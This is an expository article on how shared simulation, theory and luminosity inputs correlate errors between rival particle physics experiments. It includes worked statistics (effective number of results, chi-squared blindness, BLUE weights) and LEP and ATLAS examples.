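# Correlated errors across nominally independent physics collaborations

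## How rival physics experiments are meant to check each other

Particle physicists work in collaborations, groups of sometimes more than three thousand people that build and run one experiment and publish its results together. Since about 1980, nearly every large collider, a machine that smashes beams of particles into each other, has had at least two collaborations studying the same questions, each with its own detector and data. Physicists take agreement between them as strong evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how easily the groups could make the same mistake, and they share simulation programs, theoretical calculations, calibration methods and sometimes colleagues. An error that enters the results of two or more experiments from the same source is called a shared error. Comparing the results is a poor way to find it, because it may have shifted them all in the same direction.

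The best-known rivals are ATLAS and CMS at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. According to CERN's *ATLAS and CMS celebrate their 25th anniversaries* (2017), both groups submitted their first detector proposals on 1 October 1992. The four experiments at the LHC's predecessor, the Large Electron–Positron collider (LEP), were ALEPH, DELPHI, L3 and OPAL.

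### What a second detector is for

Detectors are expensive, so physicists have had to argue for building a second one, most recently at the Electron-Ion Collider in the United States. *Overview on Efforts for a Second Detector at the Electron-Ion Collider (EIC)* (2025) lists the usual reasons. An independent measurement guards against analysis errors, instrument faults and statistical flukes, and two detectors with different designs help to calibrate each other. The earlier design study for the same machine, *Science Requirements and Detector Concepts for the Electron-Ion Collider* (2021), adds that physicists usually believe an exciting discovery only once two experiments with different sources of error have made it.

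Rival experiments have caught each other's mistakes before. In the 1980s the UA1 collaboration at CERN mistakenly claimed to have discovered the top quark, and a second CERN experiment, UA2, could not confirm it, according to *The International Linear Collider Technical Design Report* (2013). Grannis and Montgomery (2023), in *Motivation for Two Detectors at a Particle Physics Collider*, collect more cases from CDF and DØ, the two experiments at the Tevatron, a collider near Chicago that ran until 2011. Both worked on DØ, so they are hardly neutral. In 2011 CDF found a bump in its data that looked like a new particle with a mass of 144 GeV, at a little over three standard deviations. DØ followed the same analysis procedure, saw no bump, and put the likelihood of such a particle below 1 in 100,000. CDF also corrected DØ. DØ published a mass of 6165 MeV for a particle named the Ω<sub>b</sub>,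 but CDF then measured 6054 MeV, far outside the uncertainties of either group. After a third experiment, LHCb, agreed with CDF, DØ conceded that physicists should disregard its observation, though it never found the mistake.

Disagreements between experiments sometimes stay open. DØ reported an exotic particle at 5568 MeV with a combined significance of 6.7 standard deviations, but four other experiments did not see it, and Grannis and Montgomery still considered the matter unresolved in 2023.

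These cases are good evidence that a second experiment catches errors made by only one of the two. They provide much less evidence about shared errors, because a list of disagreements cannot include an error on which both experiments agreed.

Collaborations try to lower that risk by building different machines. ATLAS measures muons (heavy relatives of the electron) with very large air-core magnets outside the rest of the detector, and it measures electrons and photons in liquid argon. CMS puts its all-silicon tracker and energy-measuring layers inside one big solenoid magnet, and it measures electrons and photons with lead tungstate crystals. Physicists also designed the LEP detectors with different strengths and weaknesses, according to *ILC Reference Design Report Volume 4* (2007). If temperature changes distort measurements made with crystals, they will not distort measurements made with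 liquid argon in the same way.

Grannis and Montgomery suspect that having separate teams matters even more than having separate hardware, because two groups find different solutions to the same problem. They also note that once one group publishes a clever method, it becomes part of the field's common methods. Before publication, groups can be strict about keeping their work separate. In 2012 ATLAS and CMS kept their Higgs boson results from each other until the day of the announcement, and Popular Science's *Hello, Higgs Boson* (2012) quotes a physicist describing odd lunches with friends from the other experiment at which nobody mentioned the search.

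### One measurement, from collision to number

The example here is the rate at which the LHC produces pairs of top quarks. The ATLAS Collaboration (2025), in *Precise measurement of the tt̄ production cross-section and lepton differential distributions*, measured it with a total uncertainty of 1.3%. The result is a cross section, which measures how often a process happens in collisions and is given in picobarns (pb). A top quark decays almost at once into a W boson and a b quark, and the W boson can decay into an electron or a muon plus a neutrino, which escapes undetected. ATLAS looked for events with one electron and one muon of opposite charge, which few other processes produce.

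Much of the work happens in simulation. An event generator uses theory and random numbers to simulate which particles come out of a collision. ATLAS used two programs in sequence. Powheg computes the highest-energy part of the collision, then Pythia 8 adds the radiation and turns quarks into the particles that reach a detector. Both programs need tables of how quarks and gluons share the proton's momentum, which theorists extract from earlier experiments.

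A second kind of program, built on the Geant4 toolkit, simulates how those particles interact with the detector. ATLAS and CMS have depended on it from the start. In a retrospective on the CERN website, a physicist describes them as the first large collider detectors whose design relied on detailed simulation of this kind, together with beam tests of detector slices. The ATLAS simulation also overlays extra proton collisions, because recorded events contain an average of 33 in addition to the interesting one.

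The trigger, a system of fast electronics and software, selects which collisions to record. About a billion collisions per second take place in each detector, and the experiment can store up to a thousand of them (Junk and Lyons, 2020, *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*). The rest are permanently lost. Reconstruction software then combines the stored signals into tracks and energy deposits, and uses these to identify electrons, muons and jets, the sprays of particles that quarks produce. Simulated events go through the same software as real ones. A neural network marks jets that probably came from b quarks.

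ATLAS selected 1,483,775 events with an electron and a muon of opposite charge. Of these, 576,725 had exactly one marked jet and 314,961 had exactly two. ATLAS used simulation to estimate that about 66,500 events in the first group and 11,700 in the second came from other processes, mostly the production of a single top quark with a W boson.

Simulation never matches a detector perfectly, so physicists correct it using well-understood processes in the detector's own data, a method called in-situ calibration. When a Z boson decays to two electrons or two muons, for example, they use one of the pair to identify the event and the other to measure how often the detector finds such a particle. In top-quark events, ATLAS also measured how often electrons and muons passed a requirement that they be separated from other particles. At low momentum, the simulated rate was about 1.5% too low for electrons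 and 1% too high for muons.

**Division by luminosity.** Luminosity converts a count of observed events into a cross section; it measures how many collisions the accelerator delivered. In the plainest form,

$$\sigma = \frac{N - N_{\text{bkg}}}{\epsilon \, L}$$

where $N$ is the number of selected events, $N_{\text{bkg}}$ the estimated background, $\epsilon$ the fraction of the wanted events that survive selection and $L$ the luminosity. ATLAS used a refinement that measures the efficiency of the b-quark marking, $\epsilon_b$, from the data:

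$$N_1 - N_1^{\text{bkg}} = L\sigma\epsilon_{e\mu}\, 2\epsilon_b(1 - C_b\epsilon_b), \qquad N_2 - N_2^{\text{bkg}} = L\sigma\epsilon_{e\mu}\, C_b\epsilon_b^2$$

Here $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of events with one and two marked jets, $\epsilon_{e\mu}$ is the fraction of all top-quark pairs that pass the electron-muon selection, and $C_b$ allows for a slight link between the two jets in an event. The two equations have two unknowns, $\sigma$ and $\epsilon_b$. With the published values $\epsilon_{e\mu} \approx 0.89\%$ and $C_b \approx 1.009$, the counts above give $\epsilon_b \approx 54\%$ and about 1.04 million selected top-quark pairs. Dividing the number of pairs by 0.0089 and by the luminosity of 140.1 inverse femtobarns gives roughly 832 pb. ATLAS used unrounded inputs and separate weights for three data-taking periods, and published 829.3 pb.

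The b-quark efficiency comes from data, but $\epsilon_{e\mu}$ still depends on simulation. It is the acceptance multiplied by the probability of finding both particles. The acceptance is the fraction of top-quark pairs that yield an electron and a muon the detector could detect, about 1.7%, and it comes directly from the event generator. The probability of finding both is a little over a half, and it comes from the detector simulation after correction with data.

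### The uncertainty budget

The full ATLAS result is 829.3 ± 1.3 ± 8.0 ± 7.3 ± 1.9 pb. The ±1.3 is the statistical uncertainty, which comes from the finite amount of data and shrinks as data grow. The other three are systematic uncertainties, which are estimates of possible errors from calibration, simulation or theory that more data alone do not remove. They cover the analysis (8.0), the luminosity (7.3) and the beam energy (1.9). Physicists add the four in quadrature, taking the square root of the sum of their squares, to get 11.1 pb.

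More data often also reduce the systematic uncertainty a little, because the calibration samples grow. But the statistical uncertainty is already 0.16%, so collecting more top quarks is no longer the way to improve this measurement.

An uncertainty is an estimate of how large an error might be, so physicists can only assign one to an error they have thought of. Junk and Lyons consider the most troublesome sources of error to be those that physicists neglect or wrongly dismiss. Barlow (2019), in *Practical statistics for particle physics*, similarly distinguishes an uncertainty, which is a normal part of measuring, from a mistake. If a meter is accurate to 0.1 volts, a reading of 12.4 volts for a true 12.3 is fine, but a reading of 124 is a mistake, which an uncertainty budget does not cover.

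One safeguard against mistakes of judgement is blind analysis, in which analysts hide the result from themselves until they have fixed the method, so that they cannot steer it, knowingly or not, towards an expected value. ATLAS multiplied the cross section by a random factor and removed the factor only after settling the uncertainties and the stability checks. Blinding does not protect against an error in an input that both experiments share, such as a wrong luminosity scale or a faulty generator, because the error shifts a hidden result just as it would a visible one.

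### What is separate and what is common

CMS has measured the same process at a slightly higher beam energy and with much less data. In *First measurement of the top quark pair production cross section*, the CMS Collaboration (2023) obtained 881 ± 23 ± 20 pb, where the last figure is the uncertainty from luminosity. CMS had its own detector, events, analysts and b-quark algorithm, and it fitted 40 categories of events at once, while ATLAS solved two equations. But like ATLAS, it used Powheg, Pythia 8 and Geant4 for its simulation. Both groups compared their results with a prediction from the same program, Top++, using the same combined set of proton tables.

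| Step | Separate for each collaboration | Often common |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Detector, recorded data | Accelerator, beam energy |
| Event generator | Program settings, choice of version | Powheg, Pythia 8, proton tables |
| Detector simulation | Computer model of its own detector | Geant4 and the physics inside it |
| Reconstruction | Most of the software, b-quark marking | The rule for grouping particles into jets |
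| Event selection | Trigger, criteria, analysts | Simulated backgrounds |
| Calibration | Z boson and jet samples | Methods, generators used to interpret the samples |
| Luminosity | Luminosity monitors | Scan technique |
| Uncertainty budget | Internal review, statistics committee | Theory estimates, joint working groups |

To set the absolute luminosity scale, operators sweep the two beams across each other while each experiment records how its collision rate changes. ATLAS relies on these scans, as in *Observation of top-quark pair production in proton-lead collisions in ATLAS* (2023), and CMS uses the same kind, called van der Meer scans. The two experiments count the collisions with different instruments.

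The ATLAS and CMS simulations differ even though they share programs. For instance, the two collaborations tune Pythia 8 to different settings, and ATLAS uses a newer version of the Powheg calculation. Their joint paper, *Combination of measurements of the top quark mass* (ATLAS and CMS Collaborations, 2024), treats their uncertainties on electrons, muons and triggers as unrelated, because each group calibrates those with its own data. It treats uncertainties from the proton tables, the simulation of overlapping collisions, the simulated backgrounds and the energy response to b-quark jets as strongly linked, and most generator uncertainties as somewhere in between.

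The ATLAS cross section shows how much of a measurement's uncertainty can come from sources that experiments share. The uncertainties from electrons, muons and jets add in quadrature to about 0.3%. Those from modelling top-quark pairs and the single-top background come to about 0.9%, and luminosity adds another 0.9%. ATLAS can reduce the modelling uncertainty by publishing a narrower quantity, the rate of top-quark pairs whose electron and muon fall within the region the detector can measure. This quantity does not need an acceptance calculated with the generator, and its uncertainty from the parton distribution functions is 0.08% instead of 0.47%. The background and luminosity uncertainties do not change.

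## What it means for two measurements to be independent

Physicists who call two experiments independent may mean that the experiments recorded separate data, so that a chance fluctuation in one has no effect on the other. They may mean that the experiments used separate instruments, so that a fault in one detector cannot affect both results. Or they may mean that the errors in the two results have no common source. Agreement between the results is weaker evidence if their errors share a source, which can happen even when the data and instruments are separate.

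Suppose two laboratories weigh the same meteorite. Each has its own balance and takes its own readings, but both calibrate with copies of one reference weight, which is slightly lighter than its label. Both will overstate the mass by the same proportion, even if the teams have no contact with each other.

According to the international guide to measurement uncertainty (JCGM, 2008), the errors in two quantities can be correlated whenever both depend on the same instrument, physical standard or reference value. In one of its examples, a 10,000-ohm resistor is built by connecting ten 1,000-ohm resistors in series, each calibrated against the same standard, which is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. Ten unrelated errors of that size would partly cancel, giving a total uncertainty of about 0.32 ohm. But an error in the standard shifts all ten resistors by the same amount in the same direction, so the correct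 uncertainty is 1 ohm, about three times as large.

The same problem arises less obviously in particle physics. T2K in Japan and MINOS in the United States both sent beams of neutrinos, very light particles that rarely interact, through hundreds of kilometres of rock to a distant detector. The experiments had different beams, distances (295 and 735 kilometres), typical energies and detector technologies. In *Combining Neutrino Oscillation Experiments with the Feldman-Cousins Method*, Waldron, Haigh and Weber (2012) still found one possible common source of error. Both experiments rely on estimates of how often neutrinos interact with matter, and their energy ranges overlap slightly. Waldron and colleagues tested the worst case, complete correlation between the errors from this source, and found a negligible effect on the combined result. They cautioned that this might not hold for later data,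 when other uncertainties would be smaller.

They also noted that one could add a single nuclear reactor experiment to the combination without accounting for correlations, but that adding several would require calculating the correlations among them. So independence is a property of a pair of results, and a collaboration's result can be practically independent of one rival's and strongly correlated with another's. Whether two collaborations are independent can also depend on the quantity they measure, because different quantities depend on different inputs.

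Shared errors are distinct from systematic errors. Many systematic errors affect only one experiment, such as those from a misaligned layer in its tracker, and a chance fluctuation can become a shared error. The JCGM guide notes that a random component in one measurement may become a systematic one in another measurement that uses the first as an input. If an old experiment happened to measure a reference value slightly too high, every later experiment that relies on the value inherits that error and cannot remove it by taking more data.

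### How much a second result adds

The simplest model splits the error of each result into a part that all the experiments share and a part of its own:

$$x_i = \mu + s + e_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the result of experiment $i$, $\mu$ is the true value, $s$ is the shared error and $e_i$ is the experiment's own error, which includes its statistical fluctuation and its private systematic errors. The shared error $s$ is a fixed but unknown number. Its standard deviation $\sigma_s$ describes how large physicists think it might be, and $\sigma_e$ does the same for $e_i$. The total uncertainty $\sigma$ of one result satisfies $\sigma^2 = \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2$.

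The correlation coefficient ρ measures how far the errors of two results move together. It is their covariance, the average product of the two errors, divided by the product of their standard deviations. The product of the errors is $(s+e_1)(s+e_2)$. If $s$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are unrelated and average to zero, every term averages to zero except $s^2$, which averages to $\sigma_s^2$. Therefore

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

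In this model, ρ is just the share of the squared uncertainty that comes from the common source.

Now average $n$ such results. The own errors partly cancel, so their contribution to the variance (the square of the uncertainty) falls to $\sigma_e^2/n$. The shared error is the same in every result, so averaging leaves it exactly as it was:

$$\sigma_{\text{average}}^2 = \sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n} = \frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(n-1)\rho)}{n}$$

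The second form follows from putting $\sigma_s^2 = \rho\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_e^2 = (1-\rho)\sigma^2$ into the first. Independent results would give $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent results that would be as precise as the $n$ correlated ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Suppose two experiments each have their own error, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and share another error with a standard deviation of 0.4. The total uncertainty of each is then $\sqrt{0.09+0.16} = 0.5$, and the correlation between their results is ρ = 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

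| Number of results | Uncertainty of the average | Uncertainty if they were independent | Effective number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.55 |

The second experiment adds about a fifth as much information as an independent one would, and experiments 11 through 100 together add almost nothing. No matter how many experiments are combined, the uncertainty never falls below 0.4, and the effective number of independent experiments never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two experiments. Here that limit is about 1.56.

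In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the same effect for decision-makers who consult several sources. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

The ATLAS top-quark measurement has a total uncertainty of about 1.3%, including a modelling uncertainty of about 0.9%. If a second experiment had the same uncertainties and shared all of the modelling error but nothing else, ρ would be about 0.45, and the two experiments together would be worth about 1.4 independent ones.

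Real experiments share several sources, and a source need not affect each result by the same amount. The general version, which Waldron and colleagues use, is

$$x_i = \mu + \sum_k c_{ik} z_k + e_i$$

where $z_k$ is the unknown error in source $k$, in units of its standard deviation, and $c_{ik}$ is how far one such unit moves result $i$. The covariance of two results is then the sum of $c_{1k}c_{2k}$ over all the sources. If a source pushes one result up and the other down, its term is negative, and averaging the two results cancels part of the error instead of preserving it. Canonero and Cowan (2024), in *Correlated Systematic Uncertainties and Errors-on-Errors in Measurement Combinations*, extend this to sources that are only partly common, by giving each source its own correlation coefficient between 0 and 1 in size. Two collaborations that use different versions of the same program would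 be an example.

### Why comparing results does not reveal a shared error

Go back to the simple model and subtract one result from the other:

$$x_1 - x_2 = (\mu + s + e_1) - (\mu + s + e_2) = e_1 - e_2$$

The shared error cancels when any number of results are compared with their average, because each result differs from that average by its own error $e_i$ minus the average of those individual errors.

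The standard test of whether results agree is chi-squared. To compute it, physicists take each result's distance from the combined value, divide it by the result's uncertainty, square it and add up the squares. For $n$ results with correctly estimated, independent errors, the expected total is $n-1$, the number of degrees of freedom. A much larger total means that somebody has underestimated an uncertainty or made a mistake. But an error $s$ shared by all the results shifts them and the combined value equally, so the distances and chi-squared stay the same whatever its size.

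Suppose the true value is 10.0, the shared error is +0.4, and the two experiments' independent errors are +0.2 and −0.1. The experiments measure 10.6 and 10.3. If neither team knows about the shared error, each will quote an uncertainty of 0.3, and chi-squared will be 0.5 for one degree of freedom, which is good agreement. The teams would then publish an average of 10.45 ± 0.21, more than two standard deviations from the truth. Without the shared error they would have measured 10.2 and 9.9, and chi-squared would still have been 0.5. A good chi-squared is therefore no evidence against an error that shifts both results by the same amount.

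An unusually low chi-squared can hint at a shared error, but only one the teams already know about. If each team includes the shared error in its quoted uncertainty of 0.5, and someone then compares the results as though they were independent, the expected chi-squared per degree of freedom is $1-\rho$, here 0.36. Agreement this close would stand out across many results, but with only two it would look like chance.

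A shared error is recognised if its source appears in the experiments' uncertainty budgets, and unrecognised if it does not. Physicists can estimate the size of a recognised shared error and calculate ρ, though the error itself remains. In the example, they would then quote an uncertainty of 0.45 for the average of the two results, instead of the 0.35 they would get by treating the results as independent. If the shared error were unrecognised, they would leave it out and quote 0.21, although the typical error in the average would still be 0.45.

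An unrecognised error in only one experiment is much less dangerous than a shared one, because it tends to show up as a disagreement between experiments, as DØ's faulty Ω<sub>b</sub> mass did.

Specialists in nuclear data combine decades of published measurements into the reference values that reactor engineers use, and users have long suspected that the uncertainties on those values are too small. In *Unrecognized Sources of Uncertainties (USU) in Experimental Nuclear Data*, Capote, Badikov and colleagues (2019) write each measurement as the true value plus three errors: one from counting statistics, one from recognised effects and one from unrecognised effects. They conclude that if a bias shifts all the available data sets in the same way, nobody could suspect it by examining those data alone.

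A clear case is californium-252, a radioactive metal whose nuclei split spontaneously. Fifteen experiments measured the average number of neutrons released per fission, which is about 3.77. The results had no outliers, and their chi-squared per degree of freedom was very close to one. Treating the fifteen as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.13%, but the 2017 international neutron standards use 0.42%. If the fifteen had been equally precise, an uncertainty of 0.42% would make them equivalent to about one and a half independent experiments.

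Capote and colleagues support a larger uncertainty with a method that does not depend on agreement between the results. Analysts break the measurement into its physical steps, judge the smallest realistic uncertainty and a conservative one for each step, and combine them. For californium this gives a range from 0.23% to 0.38%. The figure of 0.13% is well below that range and very probably too small, and Capote and colleagues suspect that it omits correlations between experiments as well as uncertainties within them. The figure of 0.42% is a little above the range, so it may be too cautious. The comparison does not show that the value of 3.77 is wrong, only that good agreement among fifteen results did not justify the precision that a simple average gave them.

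To find an unrecognised shared error, physicists need a check that does not share its source. Capote and colleagues suggest measuring the same quantity with a completely different technique. For neutron capture, one technique times the neutrons in flight and another counts the atoms that the captures produce. They also suggest sorting existing results by technique and comparing the groups. Another option is to use the value in a calculation whose result can be measured separately, such as whether a reactor core will sustain a chain reaction. This check is less conclusive, because a mismatch could come from any of the other numbers in the calculation.

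It also helps if two experiments differ in their sensitivity to the same source of error. If a faulty input shifts one result by $c_1z$ and the other by $c_2z$, their difference contains $(c_1-c_2)z$, which vanishes only if the sensitivities are equal. Building detectors on different principles is therefore of some use even when the experiments share a generator or a reference table, provided the designs respond differently to the faulty input. The difference between the results then carries some information about the shared error, which the usual method of combining results uses.

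### Combining unequal results

A plain average makes sense when all the results are equally precise. Otherwise physicists usually use the best linear unbiased estimate, or BLUE, a method from the 1930s that particle physicists took up in the 1980s. "Linear" means that the combined value is a weighted sum of the results. "Unbiased" means that the weights add up to one, so if the results are right on average, the combination is too. "Best" means that no other weights that add up to one give a smaller uncertainty.

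For two results $x_1 \pm \sigma_1$ and $x_2 \pm \sigma_2$, give the first a weight $w$ and the second $1-w$. The variance of the sum is $w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$. Choosing the $w$ that makes this smallest, and writing $v$ for the covariance $\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$, gives the formulas in Lista (2016), *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{(\sigma_2^2-v)\,x_1 + (\sigma_1^2-v)\,x_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2v}, \qquad \sigma_{\hat{x}}^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2-v^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2v}$$

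When the uncertainties are equal, this reduces to the plain average and to the $n=2$ formula above. ATLAS and CMS have used the method to combine their top quark mass measurements, and experiments at LEP and the Tevatron used it before them.

If the shared error moves both results by the same amount, the covariance $v$ equals $\sigma_s^2$, and each bracket in the first formula becomes the square of one experiment's unshared uncertainty. The weights then depend only on the unshared errors. Physicists add the shared error back at full size when they calculate the combined uncertainty.

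The combination is unbiased only if physicists know the true uncertainties and correlations, and in practice they only have estimates. In cross-section measurements, for example, the luminosity uncertainty is a percentage of the measured value. A result that comes out low by chance therefore gets a smaller absolute uncertainty and too much weight, which pulls the combined value down. *Combining parameter values or p-values* (Lyons and Chapon, 2017) gives a deliberately extreme example. A detector counts 100 ± 10 cosmic rays in one week and 1 ± 1 in the next, and the formula, applied blindly, gives 2 ± 1 per week. Nobody should combine numbers that far apart, but a milder version of the same bias affects results that look compatible. The usual remedy is to recalculate every uncertainty using the combined value, combine again, and repeat until the result stops changing.

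When ρ is larger than $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$, where $\sigma_1$ is the smaller uncertainty, the formula gives the less precise result a negative weight, and the combined value lies outside the range of the two measurements. *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* (Valassi and Chierici, 2013) combines 99 ± 4 and 101 ± 8 with ρ = 0.875, which gives weights of 1.5 and −0.5 and a combined value of 98.0 ± 3.2. The other rows of this table apply the same formula to other values of ρ.

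| Assumed ρ | Weight of 99 ± 4 | Weight of 101 ± 8 | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 99.4 ± 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 99.0 ± 4.0 |
| 0.875 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 98.0 ± 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 97.5 ± 2.3 |
| 1 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 97.0 ± 0.0 |

Lyons and Chapon explain why a value below both measurements is reasonable. If the errors are strongly correlated, both results probably lie on the same side of the truth, and the more precise one is probably closer to it. The truth then probably lies beyond the more precise result.

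In the last row, ρ is exactly 1, so neither experiment has any error of its own, and a single unknown $z$ moves the first result by $4z$ and the second by $8z$. The results differ by 2, so $4z = 2$, and $z$ is 0.5. The first result is therefore 2 too high, and the true value is 97. The shared error cancels completely. According to a thesis on the OPAL experiment, *Studies of event shape observables with the OPAL detector at LEP*, this is legitimate provided that physicists know ρ and the ratio of the two uncertainties precisely enough.

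In a minimum-variance weighted average of two measurements, the less precise result gets a negative weight when the correlation ρ exceeds $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$, where $\sigma_1$ is the smaller total uncertainty and $\sigma_2$ the larger. This cannot happen if the common source of error moves both results by the same amount, because the shared part cannot be larger than $\sigma_1$. Anyone who obtains a negative weight has therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the common source moves the less precise result further. Sometimes they have good grounds for that, but sometimes they have simply set ρ to 1 for every systematic uncertainty because it seemed cautious.

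Valassi and Chierici argue that assuming full correlation is often not cautious. In the table, the uncertainty rises until ρ reaches 0.5, then falls. It drops by more than a quarter between ρ = 0.875 and ρ = 0.95, although neither experiment has recorded new data. Lista adds that this assumption gives the largest uncertainty only when the experiments' own errors dominate.

Capote and colleagues saw the same effect in the californium data when they assumed a single correlation coefficient ρ for every pair of experiments. The uncertainty of the combined value rose from 0.11% at ρ = 0 to 0.18% near ρ = 0.3, then fell to 0.03% as ρ approached 1. They did not intend this as a realistic model, since the fifteen experiments used very different techniques. Researchers in their field had already seen such results often enough to name the problem Peelle's pertinent puzzle.

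Lyons and Chapon doubt that combining very highly correlated results is sensible. They are considering several groups within one collaboration that analyse nearly the same data in slightly different ways. They would have the collaboration publish one analysis, chosen for its expected precision without regard to any of the results, and treat the others as confirmation.

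## Shared luminosity calibration

A luminosity that is 1% too low gives a cross section that is 1% too high. Collaborations that calibrate their luminosity in the same way can all make the same error. The four LEP experiments shared two luminosity errors, one recognised and one unrecognised, in one of their best-known measurements. Physicists published corrections for both in 2019, nineteen years after LEP closed. The LHC experiments calibrate differently from the LEP experiments, but for several years they all applied the same inaccurate correction.

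### Counting neutrino types at LEP

LEP collided electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts. To measure luminosity, the experiments counted Bhabha scattering events, in which an electron and a positron deflect each other. Theorists can calculate the rate of these events very precisely. Most of the deflections are tiny, so each experiment placed small detectors called luminometers close to the beam on both sides of the collision point. Most luminometers covered angles of about 25 to 60 milliradians (mrad), or 1.5 to 3.5 degrees, while DELPHI's extended to larger angles. Dividing the number of Bhabha events by the calculated cross section gives the luminosity.

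The measured number of light neutrino types depended heavily on luminosity. LEP produced millions of Z bosons, which can decay into quarks, into charged leptons (electrons, muons or taus) or into neutrinos, which escape. Every type of light neutrino gives the Z another way to decay, which lowers the rate at which it produces quarks. Physicists can therefore count the types from that rate without detecting the neutrinos.

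They describe each kind of decay by a width, Γ, which is proportional to its rate. At the peak of Z production, the cross section for producing quarks, which detectors see as particles called hadrons, is

$$\sigma_{\text{had}} = \frac{12\pi}{m_Z^2}\,\frac{\Gamma_{ee}\,\Gamma_{\text{had}}}{\Gamma_Z^2}$$

where $m_Z$ is the mass of the Z, $\Gamma_{ee}$ and $\Gamma_{\text{had}}$ are its widths for electrons and hadrons, and $\Gamma_Z$ is its total width. The three charged leptons have almost the same width, $\Gamma_{\ell\ell}$. Writing $R$ for $\Gamma_{\text{had}}/\Gamma_{\ell\ell}$ and rearranging gives $\Gamma_Z/\Gamma_{\ell\ell} = \sqrt{12\pi R/(m_Z^2\sigma_{\text{had}})}$. But the total width is also the sum of its parts: hadrons, three charged leptons and $N_\nu$ types of neutrino. Setting the two expressions equal gives

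$$N_\nu\,\frac{\Gamma_{\nu\nu}}{\Gamma_{\ell\ell}} = \sqrt{\frac{12\pi}{m_Z^2}\,\frac{R}{\sigma_{\text{had}}}} - R - 3$$

apart from a small correction for the mass of the tau. The square root is about 29.7, and the whole right-hand side comes to 5.943. Theory gives 1.991 for the ratio on the left, so $N_\nu$ is about 2.985.

The subtraction makes the inferred number of neutrino types sensitive to luminosity. If the measured luminosity is 0.1% too low, $\sigma_{\text{had}}$ is 0.1% too high and the square root is 0.05% too low, or about 0.015. Dividing this by 1.991 gives an error of 0.0075 in that number.

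The table shows the four published results. The other columns come from *Beam-beam effects on the luminosity measurement at LEP* (2019), in which Voutsinas, Perez and colleagues calculated how far the beams' electric and magnetic fields had biased each experiment's luminosity measurement.

| Experiment | Published number of neutrino types | Angles counted (mrad) | Luminosity bias at the Z peak | Change in the number after correction |
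|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALEPH | 2.983 ± 0.013 | 30.4–49.5 | −0.103% | +0.0077 |
| DELPHI | 2.984 ± 0.017 | 44.9–113.6 | −0.056% | +0.0042 |
| L3 | 2.978 ± 0.014 | 32.0–54.0 | −0.096% | +0.0071 |
| OPAL | 2.984 ± 0.013 | 31.3–51.6 | −0.106% | +0.0079 |

Each published uncertainty includes 0.0050 that the collaborations knew they shared, mostly from the theoretical Bhabha rate. Treating the four results as independent would give a combined uncertainty of about 0.0070. Removing the shared 0.0050, averaging the rest and adding the shared part back gives 0.0082, the published figure. The combined value, 2.9840 ± 0.0082, was about two standard deviations below 3. A chance fluctuation of that size is not rare, but the shortfall stayed in the reference tables for two decades.

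### How the beams bent the electrons

LEP's beams travelled in bunches, each with more than 100 billion particles. At OPAL in 1994, an electron had to scatter off a positron at an angle of about 31 mrad to reach the inner edge of the luminometer. On the way, it passed through or alongside the rest of the oncoming positron bunch, which attracted it. Its own bunch had almost no effect, because the electric and magnetic forces between particles travelling together nearly cancel. The positrons bent electrons at this angle towards the beam axis by 12.8 microradians on average. That is only 0.04% of the angle, but it caused some electrons that would have hit the inner edge of the luminometer to pass inside it undetected.

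At the outer edge, the same bending brought in some electrons that would otherwise have missed. But Bhabha scattering becomes much rarer as the angle grows, with a rate proportional to $1/\theta^3$, so the luminometer gained fewer electrons there than it lost at the inner edge. For inner and outer angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and average deflections $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the fractional change in the count is

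$$\frac{\Delta N}{N} = -\frac{2}{\theta_1^{-2}-\theta_2^{-2}}\left(\frac{\delta_1}{\theta_1^3}-\frac{\delta_2}{\theta_2^3}\right)$$

At OPAL, $\delta_2$ was 11.2 microradians, and the loss was about five times the gain. The rounded values give a bias of −0.104%. Voutsinas and colleagues found −0.106%, or −0.111% after allowing for radiated photons and OPAL's selection rules. OPAL had quoted an experimental uncertainty of 0.034% on its luminosity, plus 0.054% from theory, so the bias was about three times the experimental uncertainty. All four experiments underestimated their luminosities, which made their hadron cross sections too high and their numbers of neutrino species too low.

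DELPHI had only about half the bias because it counted electrons at larger angles, where the same deflection matters less. In principle, a difference in sensitivity like this can expose a shared error, but here it was too small to detect. The focusing should have made DELPHI's neutrino count about 0.0037 higher than OPAL's, while the uncertainty on the difference was about 0.020, even excluding the uncertainty they shared.

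Comparing all four results would not have helped either. Their chi-squared, calculated with only the unshared uncertainties, was about 0.14 for three degrees of freedom. Correcting each result for the focusing raises it to about 0.17.

Voutsinas and colleagues also considered whether the LEP data could confirm the effect directly. The bunches were much wider than they were tall, so they should have bent electrons more strongly up and down than sideways. Even with data from all four experiments, this pattern would have a significance of only about 0.8 standard deviations. A test based on where along the beam each collision took place would reach 1.4 standard deviations.

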